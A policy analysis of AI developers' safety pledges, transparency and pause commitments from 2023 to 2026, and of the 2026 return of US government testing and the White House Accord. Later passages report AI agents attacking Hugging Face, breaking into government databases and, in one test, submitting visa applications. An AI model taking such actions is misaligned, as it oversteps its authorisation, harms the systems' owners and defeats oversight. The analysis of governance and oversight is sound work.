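The leading AI developers did not visibly stop testing their models when the US government lost interest in asking them to. But most published less about their models in 2025 than in 2024, and by mid-2026 four had weakened promises to pause development if a model became too dangerous. The government's change in policy may have contributed, but competition, new laws and more capable models were also changing companies' behaviour.

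### What companies promised the White House in 2023

In July 2023, three months before Biden signed his AI order, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined in September 2023, and Apple joined in July 2024.

The companies promised to test major new models for dangers such as help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and self-copying, and to involve outside experts. They also promised to share information about risks, guard their models' weights against theft, reward outsiders who reported flaws, and publish what their models could and could not do. Finally, they promised to mark AI-generated sound and images, research harms to society, and use AI on problems such as climate change.

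The companies intended to keep their voluntary commitments to the White House until regulations covered the same issues. The White House set no penalties and no way to check compliance. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that Trump left the pledges in place when he revoked the 2023 order. A company that ignored them after January 2025 would still have been breaking its word, though the government showed little sign of caring.

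### How far companies kept their word

Wang and colleagues turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had outside experts test its models. Two researchers separately answered all 30 for each of the 16 companies. They agreed on about three-quarters of the 480 answers, and the whole team settled the rest. The team accepted only evidence that the companies themselves had published by 31 December 2024. A zero therefore means that the team found no adequate public evidence, though the company may have kept the promise in private.

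The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%), while Apple scored 13%. The table shows the average for each commitment and the scores of four leading developers.

| Commitment | All 16 companies | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marking AI-generated content | 92% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
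| Public reporting | 64% | 71% | 100% | 86% | 71% |
| Research on harms to society | 55% | 75% | 50% | 100% | 75% |
| Sharing information on risks | 53% | 100% | 100% | 75% | 75% |
| Testing for dangers | 35% | 100% | 100% | 67% | 67% |
| Work on society's greatest challenges | 35% | 67% | 0% | 67% | 67% |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 34% | 100% | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| Protecting model weights | 23% | 67% | 67% | 33% | 0% |

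Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, whether the average is the 17% in the paper's summary or the 23% in its detailed results. The two figures differ because Palantir gets zero in the summary and full marks in the detailed results. The high score for marking AI-generated content is misleading, since companies that make no audio or images passed automatically.

The low averages for testing and security partly reflect who signed. Companies such as Salesforce and Adobe made the same promises as OpenAI, although some signatories largely don't develop their own models. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group for the largest developers, averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten companies. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they had tested for every danger listed in the pledges. Wang and colleagues also credited only these two with sharing non-public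 information with the government, through their 2024 testing agreements with the US institute.

These scores don't show how much difference the pledges made, because nobody scored the same companies before July 2023. OpenAI had already published a report on GPT-4's risks in March 2023, so it would have earned some of its 83% without the pledges. Wang and colleagues stopped gathering evidence three weeks before Trump revoked the order, so their scores are only a baseline for judging what happened next.

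### Public disclosure in 2024 and 2025

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which academic researchers compile, has measured companies' openness before and after the revocation. It gives each developer up to 100 points for disclosing how it builds its main model, what the model can do, and how people use it. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports average scores of 37 in October 2023, 58 in May 2024 and 41 in December 2025.

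Openness rose while the 2023 order was in force and fell back after Trump revoked it. This is not strong evidence that the government's demands worked, because the researchers changed their method both times. In 2024 they asked companies to submit reports, and much of that year's rise came from information that companies first published in those reports. In 2025 they replaced 55 of the 100 indicators and altered another 36, deliberately making several harder to satisfy. They also added companies that had never taken part, including DeepSeek and xAI, which scored poorly.

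Comparing the same companies removes one of these problems. These are the scores of the five large American developers that appear in all three editions:

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 |
| Average | 38 | 50 | 38 |

All five companies' scores fell in 2025, but three fell by only two to six points, which harder questions alone could explain. Meta and OpenAI fell much further, in part because they withheld information they had given before. In 2024 OpenAI named the company whose computers it trained on, but in 2025 it did not. Meta stopped saying how many chips it had used and gave only the type, though the White House had never asked companies to publish the number. Wan and colleagues link such losses to AI's shift from a research field to a commercial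 market. Competition is the obvious explanation, since a rival can learn something from a chip count.

Companies also became less willing to submit transparency reports. Fourteen of the 19 developers contacted for *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) submitted one. In 2025, only seven of 23 did. Microsoft, which had submitted a report the year before, declined. One company said that its team was too busy, and another that this kind of openness did not suit a firm selling to businesses. The researchers compiled reports themselves for six of the companies that had not submitted one, including Anthropic, and those reports scored about half as much as the others. The drop in participation may reflect stricter questions as well as weaker political pressure.

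### Safety results at release

Wan and colleagues found that 12 of the 13 companies in the 2025 index published tests of what their models could do. Only four (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) tested for risks before release and published the results at the same time as the model.

Wang and colleagues credited Google, Meta and Amazon with publishing safety evaluations by the end of 2024, but none of the three met the 2025 index's test for its main model, which in Google's case was Gemini 2.5. Meta released no technical report for Llama 4, although it had published one for Llama 2. The 2025 index required companies to publish on time, but Wang and colleagues did not, so Google and Amazon may have become slower to publish, or they may never have been prompt.

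A company racing its competitors has a reason to release a model before the safety report is ready. It may also have a legal reason to disclose little, since a published risk could help someone who later sues the company. Both pressures existed under Biden, but by 2025 officials in Washington were less likely to complain.

Disclosure did improve in one area, the protection of model weights. This was the weakest area at the end of 2024, when 11 of the 16 companies that had made the White House pledges had published nothing about it. In the 2025 index, 8 of 13 companies described how they prevented theft. The two groups overlap only partly, and some companies disclosed this only because the researchers asked. Still, it shows that a few questions from academics can get companies to publish information that they didn't publish in response to a White House pledge.

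### Safety grades

The AI Safety Index covers more of what companies do about dangerous models. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, publishes the index and leaves the grading to outside experts. The first edition, from 2024, is the closest available measure of what companies did before the commitments were dropped. A forum post, *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*, quotes its results. The later grades come from the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026).

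| Company | 2024 | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | D+ or lower | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | D+ or lower | C | C |
| Meta | F | D | D+ |
| xAI | D+ or lower | D | F |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | D+ or lower | D | D- |

The four companies at the top of the table had better grades in 2026 than in 2024, even though the US government was asking less of them. This is some evidence against the view that companies relaxed across the board once Biden left office. It doesn't prove that they became safer, because the experts choose how much weight to give each indicator and rely mostly on what companies publish. A company can raise its grade by writing down what it already did. For example, *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) reports that five leading companies answered the institute's survey for the first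 time in December 2025. Their answers gave the experts more to credit.

The experts also found in 2026 that almost no company had a truly independent review of its safety evaluations. OpenAI indicated that outsiders had finished testing its model only "after some period of broad internal use". There is no earlier measure of either practice to show whether it had become worse.

### The promises that companies took back

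In March 2025, six weeks after the revocation, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, noticed that Anthropic had removed the 2023 White House commitments from its website. People of Color in Tech's *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025) reported that Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, then said the company still intended to honour them. The removal looks like a response to the new government, since little else had changed in those weeks that would make the old pledges embarrassing. But Anthropic continued to test its models and publish the results, so it seems to have changed little beyond what its website displayed.

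Anthropic made a more serious change to its commitment on pausing. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, specified the safeguards the company would need before training or releasing models with certain dangerous abilities, and Anthropic promised to stop if it could not put them in place. On 24 February 2026, it published a new version without this promise. The policy now separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry.

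The company gave three reasons in its announcement (Anthropic, 2026). First, it had struggled to tell whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer easily argue that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high either. Slower laboratory trials finished only after more powerful models had appeared. Second, one company might be unable to build some of the strongest safeguards without help. Third, federal action on safety had moved slowly in an "anti-regulatory political climate".

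Competition was also part of the reasoning. One executive said it made no sense to make promises alone "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Firstpost quotes a company statement that blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. These reasons are plausible, though a company that wants to keep selling its best models would naturally prefer to blame circumstances. The promise became much harder to keep as models grew more capable, because they were getting closer to the point where it might require a pause.

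Observers disagree about how much the old promise restrained Anthropic. Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that they already thought the company was unlikely to pause. Since its second version, the policy had contained a footnote allowing Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same threshold without equivalent ones. They also stress that Anthropic did not lower any existing safeguard in 2026. But it stopped promising security strong enough to keep out state-backed thieves, and now only recommends that the industry build it. Instead, Anthropic promised to report regularly on the overall risk from its models and to publish a list of nonbinding safety goals.

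Parts of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy changed what the company did. Anthropic says it developed better filters for blocking questions about chemical and biological weapons to comply with the policy. It switched on these safeguards in May 2025, four months after Trump revoked Biden's AI order, when no federal rule required them. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reported that many outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its word, and that some now considered company pledges worthless. Calling them worthless goes too far, given the safeguards Anthropic adopted under the policy.

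By July 2026 OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened their promises to pause, according to the Future of Life Institute. OpenAI's policy now lets the company adjust its requirements if competitors release dangerous models without similar safeguards. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* describes a vicious circle in which looser commitments speed up development, which gives every company a reason to loosen its commitments further.

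The American government's reversal can explain only part of this. The 2023 White House pledges did not mention pausing. Governments came closest to asking for it in Seoul in May 2024, where companies including these four promised not to deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below their own thresholds. Nobody revoked that promise, but by 2026 no large government was pressing companies to keep it. Anthropic had also hoped that its thresholds would prompt governments to require the same of everyone, but the administration's hostility to regulation made that look unlikely. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) similarly concluded that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had a durable replacement.

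### Where laws took over

Companies kept publishing safety frameworks, which explain how they will assess and control dangerous models. By early 2026, eleven companies had followed Anthropic in publishing one, according to Williams and Freund. In the summer of 2026, all five American developers in the AI Safety Index had a framework and had been updating it as deadlines under European and state laws approached.

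New laws such as California's SB 53, which requires large developers to have a safety plan, probably explain some of this persistence. Anthropic now has two documents, its voluntary policy and a separate framework for complying with SB 53 and other rules. The February 2026 version of the voluntary policy no longer covers nuclear and radiological weapons or mentions cyberattacks. The compliance framework still covers all of these, according to the page where Anthropic tracks its commitments. Anthropic faced the same competitors in both cases, but it could change the voluntary policy freely and wrote the compliance framework for regulators.

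The law can't explain why the frameworks exist, though, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all adopted theirs long before SB 53.

The European Union's code of practice, a voluntary guide to complying with its AI Act, has had a visible but smaller effect. Google added harmful manipulation to its list of risks, which matches a category in the code. But Wan and colleagues, one of whom helped write the code, thought the code was too recent to have changed how much companies disclosed in 2025. The French company Mistral signed the code but still had no safety framework in June 2026, two months before the EU could impose fines.

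### What a comparison over time can show

A before-and-after comparison shows that companies' conduct changed, and roughly when, but not how much of the change the government's decision caused. Measuring that would require similar companies that faced the same market and technical progress but had never been under American pressure. No such group exists, because every leading developer sells to American customers or competes with companies that do.

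The closest available comparison is with companies that never made the White House pledges. Nine companies appear in both the 2024 and 2025 editions of the transparency index, and six of them had signed. If the government's loss of interest had caused the fall in openness, the signatories should have fallen further than the others. They fell by about four points on average, though IBM gained 31. Of the three that had not signed, Mistral lost 37 points, AI21 Labs lost a few and Writer gained 16. Nine companies are too few to settle the question, but these results don't support the idea that losing White House attention was the main cause. A company's customers seem to matter more. IBM and Writer both sell mainly to businesses, which want to know what they are buying.

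The index also measures only what companies tell the public, so it cannot show whether they told officials less after the 2023 order's confidential reporting requirement ended.

### Idle demands or lasting habits

Where companies' conduct didn't change after the commitments were dropped, the government's demands may never have affected it. OpenAI was testing for dangerous abilities before the White House asked, and a company that sells a model to banks and hospitals has its own reasons to find out what might go wrong. If so, the pledges described what the best companies were already doing, and those companies continued when the government lost interest.

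Alternatively, the demands may have changed what the companies did, and the companies may have continued out of habit. By 2025 the large developers had testing teams, published frameworks and contacts in government, and dismantling these would have taken effort and attracted criticism. Access for government testers fits this explanation best. Companies couldn't give models to an American institute until the government founded one, so this access was a real addition to what they were already doing. Anthropic still listed both the American and British institutes among its outside testers in July 2026, eighteen months after the revocation. But the companies also get free expert advice from the testers, so self-interest could also explain why the access continued.

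xAI, founded in 2023, never made the White House pledges and so had no such habit to keep. In 2026 the AI Safety Index's experts found no evidence that it had a meaningful safety team. That fits the habit reading, though it may only reflect what xAI's owner wanted. Meta is a harder case, because it signed in the first group and still suffered the largest fall in openness of the five big American developers. If the pledges had created a habit of disclosure there, it did not survive the first year without pressure.

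For testing, the idle reading seems closer to the truth at OpenAI and Anthropic, but there is too little evidence to judge most other companies. Nobody outside the companies knows how many people they had testing models for dangers in 2024, or how long those testers had before each release.

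## The return of US government testing and pledges in 2026

On 5 May 2026 the US institute signed agreements to test new models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before their public release. Fifteen months earlier, President Trump had revoked Biden's 2023 order, and the White House had called the order's control over AI development onerous. In September Trump and six AI companies signed a one-page set of safety pledges, and in December his officials and the companies agreed on dates for carrying them out. All of this depended on the companies' consent, because the administration revived and extended the voluntary part of Biden's policy but not the compulsory part.

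### Why officials wanted more testing

When Biden signed the 2023 order, cyberattacks by AI were mostly a prediction. By spring 2026, the best models could find flaws in widely used software and turn some of them into working attacks. A criminal could use that ability against a bank, or a foreign government could use it against a federal agency. If officials first learn what a model can do on the day it is released, they have no time to fix their own systems beforehand.

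The administration could take this danger seriously without changing its position on "AI safety". Lutnick had put cybersecurity on the institute's list of "demonstrable risks" in 2025, and officials could treat the theft of a federal database as a security failure regardless of their view of Biden's policy.

The timing also suggests that cyberattacks were the main reason. The day before the Commerce Department announced the agreements, news reports said that the White House was considering executive action on cybersecurity and "pre-clearance" of new models, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. Axios called this a sharp change from an approach that prioritized rapid innovation to beat China. The order Trump signed on 2 June then set up a classified process for measuring models' skill at cyberattacks.

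### The debate over checks before release

In May 2026 the administration was reportedly discussing pre-clearance, which normally means that a company can't release a product until the government approves it. That would be close to a licence, and stricter than the 2023 order, which only made companies report what they were doing. The same administration had earlier thrown out that reporting duty.

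The main case for an official check is that a developer racing its competitors has a reason to play down a worrying test result, while other people bear most of the harm if the model is dangerous. But officials would need to test quickly and decide how much risk was too much, and the US institute had only a few dozen staff. Delay can also make people less safe, because a model that finds flaws for attackers can find the same flaws for the people who repair them. And a government could withhold approval to punish a company it disliked, which was a realistic worry in 2026, when the White House had just pushed out an institute director over his ties to Anthropic.

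The White House chose something weaker than pre-clearance. Under the June order, officials drew up a voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models but kept it confidential. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), dated 9 September, a group of AI policy advocates urged Trump to publish it. They objected to the secrecy of a process that gave the government priority access to frontier models, not to government review itself. Their complaint was reasonable, because outsiders can't tell whether officials treat every company alike without seeing the rules for who hands over a model and when. Some test results should stay secret because they could help an attacker, but that hardly applies to these rules.

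By July the heads of the three best-known laboratories, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, had published their own plans for AI regulation. All three wanted independent testing and a US-led body but disagreed about Washington's role, according to *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026). Vice-President Vance had warned in Paris that dominant companies ask for rules that suit them, and independent testing would indeed burden a small competitor more than Google. But the three men also knew better than almost anyone what their unreleased models could do.

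### What the May agreements allow

The agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI let the government evaluate models before and after release and carry out related research. Companies may also give the government versions with some or all safeguards removed, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026).

An ordinary commercial model refuses many requests for help with an attack. A tester who gets only refusals learns that the safeguards work on those requests, but not what the model could do for someone who got around them or stole the model. Removing the safeguards lets the tester measure this, and comparing the two versions shows how much protection the safeguards provide.

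The institute also renegotiated its August 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI*. A spokesperson told Axios that both partnerships were continuing under updated memorandums. The new terms followed Lutnick's instructions to the institute and Trump's AI Action Plan, which suggests more attention to national security.

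Five major developers had now agreed to government testing, compared with two in 2024. The agreements allow government staff to run tests themselves, whereas the 2023 order only required companies to report tests they had already run. But the order would have covered any developer above its computing threshold, whether or not it agreed, and officials would have learned about training runs months in advance. The May announcement did not include Meta, which the order's reporting rule would probably have covered eventually.

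The institute gained no legal power in May, and the companies still decide whether to hand over a model, when to release it and what to do about any weakness the testers find.

A company may not feel entirely free to refuse a voluntary test. The administration's export controls on Anthropic's models and its reported request to delay British testing show how much it can interfere with a developer's business. A company that depends on officials' goodwill for exports and federal contracts has good reasons to cooperate. Officials can apply this pressure quickly, but they can apply it unevenly, and a company has no clear rule to appeal to.

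### The incidents that led to the Accord

After OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, more incidents followed. By late September, reports of AI models breaking into government databases were becoming common, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026).

Political pressure grew as well. On 15 September, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, pressed congressional leaders to hold a vote on their AI bill (Solender, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, 2026). Around then, Altman and Amodei both said that AI development needed to slow down (ABC News, *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, 2026).

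Trump invited the companies' leaders to the White House on 29 September. After lunch he published a document that he called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, although its own heading was "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". The one-page text begins from the principle that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". It then sets out what Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, quotes as "four layers of controls and auditing":

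1. The company monitors what its models can do, and how well they follow their developer's intentions, during training and use. Its controls should cover cyber, biological and chemical threats, and should stop models from hacking into other systems.
2. An internal team makes sure that those controls work.
3. Outside evaluators assess the company.
4. An independent committee of the company's board reviews reports on its progress.

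Tom's Hardware's *Top AI tech executives promise to ‘self-police’ AI development* gives the closest account of the first two layers and lists the signatories: Sundar Pichai for Google's parent company, Alphabet; Amodei for Anthropic; Mark Zuckerberg for Meta; Greg Brockman for OpenAI; Jensen Huang for Nvidia; Elon Musk for xAI (by then part of his company SpaceX); and Trump himself. Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, came to the lunch, but neither Amazon nor Microsoft signed. Only Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI had therefore agreed to both government testing in May and the Accord in September.

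The administration announced no way to enforce the Accord. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump called it "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. His AI adviser David Sacks welcomed it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility for safety. Amodei and Zuckerberg described it as only a start.

Most of the Accord's first and third layers repeat what leading companies promised Biden's White House in 2023, when they agreed to test for dangers and involve outside experts. The internal team and the board committee add more. That same day, the New York Times reported that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal security warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. A board committee that heard directly from the employees who saw the danger might have helped. But the job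 of the Accord's internal team is to check that controls work, which is much weaker than the power to stop a release.

### A task force and its deadlines

In the week after the lunch, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to oversee AI policy (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, 2026). Its chair is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Curi (2026) reported in *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* that its tasks include reconciling fiercely divided factions in the Cabinet. These divisions may help explain why the policy had seemed inconsistent all year.

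An Anthropic model undergoing tests had submitted visa applications, according to a State Department spokesman cited in *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026), and this prompted the task force's first action. By mid-October the task force had adopted a charter, started a 120-day clock that should run out in February 2027, and told AI companies to report such incidents. It warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). The warning was much sterner than anything in the Accord, which the same administration had signed two weeks earlier.

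The Accord had no dates until 3 December, when the task force met the six companies. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists what each company agreed to do. By 31 December, each will form an internal team to monitor safety, hire an outside auditor, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, each will have minimum internal standards for those controls and will "aim to" hold a meeting of an independent board committee.

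Dates make the pledges easier to check. In January, anyone will be able to ask whether Meta, for example, has hired an auditor, whereas nobody could have said when a company had broken the original text. The new pledges are also more specific than the 2023 White House pledges.

But a company could meet all these dates without learning anything new about its models. As Stan points out, the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The sequence is also odd, since companies will hire auditors a month before their own minimum standards are due. Hiring early could make sense if the auditors help write the standards, but they would then be auditing rules they had helped design. The standards are internal, so six companies could adopt six different minimums.

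### The attempt to require reviews by law

While Trump was meeting the executives on 29 September, Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, asked the Senate to pass a bill that would have made reviews compulsory. Roll Call reported that under the bill, a new AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department would set enforceable technical standards and security controls. Developers of frontier models would need safety plans and would have to give the board access to each new model at least 45 days before release. They would also have to report safety and security incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if national security was in imminent danger.

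The 45-day review would have been a large change for companies used to releasing models every few weeks. If six developers each released one new model a month, the board would have about nine under review at any time. The US institute did not have enough staff to handle that many, so the board would have needed a much larger budget or a narrow definition of a new model. The rule on incidents was milder. Warner's bill allowed 30 days to report them, twice as long as California already gives large developers for most serious incidents.

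Warner asked for unanimous consent, which lets the Senate pass a bill immediately if no senator objects. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, blocked the bill by objecting. His objection shows very little about how many senators opposed mandatory reviews. At least one Republican, Hawley, supported them, and wrote in the Washington Post that day that models should have to undergo government testing before release.

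Cruz thought the bill gave too much authority to the board and the Commerce Department, and preferred a role for "independent judges". He wanted any federal standard to deal with what he called a patchwork of state laws. He also stressed competition with China and warned against legislating hastily. His warning about haste had some merit because Warner's bill did not yet have a number, although Warner said he had pared the bill down as far as possible.

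Cruz was working on his own bill about catastrophic risks with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar and the Republican leader, John Thune, but that effort had also stopped. Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, reported that morning that the committee would not act before the November election. Cruz said he was frustrated by the lack of agreement and that the committee could only take up the bill in the session after the election. Warner promised to keep pushing his own version, according to Belmore (2026), in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill*. No law requiring reviews before release appears to have passed by early December.

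### The case for self-regulation

Trump defended self-regulation partly by vouching for technology leaders. When a reporter asked why the public should trust them to police themselves, he replied, "Because they're outstanding people." Duball reports that he also made a better argument, that frontier models are so complex that they are very hard for outsiders to examine. The companies do know their models best. Detailed rules written in 2024 would have been designed for models that nobody used by 2026. House Speaker Mike Johnson argued that technical progress had made the House's own earlier proposals for AI law obsolete.

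The administration could add that its approach produced results faster than Congress did, since the six companies had signed a document and then agreed to dates while the senators had not agreed on a draft. The Accord also leaves room for legislation, because its signatories accepted that its steps might later become law, as Roll Call reported. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, called the Accord a positive step in many ways but said it left questions about frontier AI unanswered.

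Existing laws still apply under self-regulation. Trump named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could catch people who misused AI. OpenAI faced a class-action lawsuit in California over the Hugging Face attack, and Anthropic warned investors that it might face "significant and unpredictable legal claims". If a company writes its new controls into the safety plan that California's SB 53 requires, the state could penalise it for ignoring them.

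Critics replied that the companies' incentives were the problem, even if their engineers were capable. Senator Brian Schatz of Hawaii, who co-sponsored Warner's bill, asked whether companies preparing some of the largest share offerings in history would put safety ahead of their share price. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, told NPR that reducing the risks would require legal liability, regulation and a change to the race between developers, because the public bears the consequences of developers' unsafe decisions.

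The critics have the stronger case on enforcement. Listed companies also choose and pay their financial auditors, but the law requires an audit, outside bodies set the accounting standards, and an auditor who approves false accounts can end up in court. The Accord uses auditors but lacks these safeguards. The models' complexity is a reason to let specialists write the tests, but it doesn't justify letting companies ignore the results. The administration's own institute had been testing these models for two years, which also weakens Trump's point that outsiders can't get into them.

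### Four arrangements compared

| | Who is bound | To what | Who checks | Who can end it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 2023 order | Federal agencies, and any developer or owner of a computing cluster above the thresholds | Agencies: about 150 tasks. Companies: reports on training plans, security and test results | The Commerce Department, from the companies' own reports | The president, alone |
| Agreements of August 2024 | OpenAI and Anthropic, by consent | Access to major new models before and after release; joint research | The US institute, working with the UK institute | In practice, either side |
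| Agreements of May 2026 | Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, plus OpenAI and Anthropic on renegotiated terms, all by consent | Access before and after release, if the company chooses with safeguards removed; joint research | The US institute | In practice, either side |
| The Accord, September 2026 | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, by a "morally binding" pledge | Internal controls, a monitoring team, outside evaluation and a board committee | The company's own team and board, and auditors it hires | Any company, for itself, with no announced penalty |

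Only the 2023 order could apply to a company that did not want to take part. The three later arrangements differ mostly in who checks the models. Government staff test them under the agreements, while the companies organise the checks themselves under the Accord. None of the four lets an official stop a release, though Warner's bill might have allowed this if its standards had been strict enough.

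All four are also easy to abandon. A future president could tell the institute to stop testing as easily as Trump revoked the order. A company that left the Accord would face bad publicity and anger from the White House. That may be a serious deterrent under Trump, but it could matter little under a successor with no interest in the pledges.

### What explains the return

One reading of 2026 is that governments and companies act on safety when they see a danger or an advantage, regardless of earlier promises. Trump was not bound by Biden's commitments and had campaigned against the main one, but his officials expanded testing once models could attack computer networks, and obtained the Accord after a summer of incidents. Google, Microsoft and xAI had no 2024 testing agreements with the institute to honour. On this reading, the earlier promises mattered little, because officials would have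 demanded tests in 2026 even if Biden had never asked for any.

Fear alone may explain the testing in 2026, but it doesn't necessarily explain earlier testing. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to government testing in August 2024, when the danger looked more remote. Without Biden's institute, they would have had nobody to make that agreement with. If fear alone produced testing, the government would probably have started in the spring of 2026, about twenty months later than it did.

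The other reading is that the return of testing owed more to what survived 2025. Lutnick had kept the institute, its specialists and its agreements, so in 2026 officials could renegotiate two existing agreements and offer similar ones to three more companies. Biden's officials had taken almost ten months from announcing the institute to signing its first agreements. If Lutnick had closed it in June 2025, a new office that started in May 2026 and took as long would not have signed anything until early 2027. Even a frightened government that moved faster would have needed more than a few weeks to train experienced testers.

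This reading also has limits, because in June the White House gave the classified measurement of cyberattack skills to other agencies. It therefore had other experts to turn to and did not treat the institute as indispensable.

Alarm about cyberattacks best explains why the administration wanted more testing, and the surviving institute explains how it could arrange that testing so quickly. Testing also continued through 2025, when official interest was at its lowest, which counts against alarm as the whole explanation. The Accord fits the alarm reading better. Six companies could sign it on the day of a single lunch because it relies on their own teams and on auditors they hire, and so needed no government testers.
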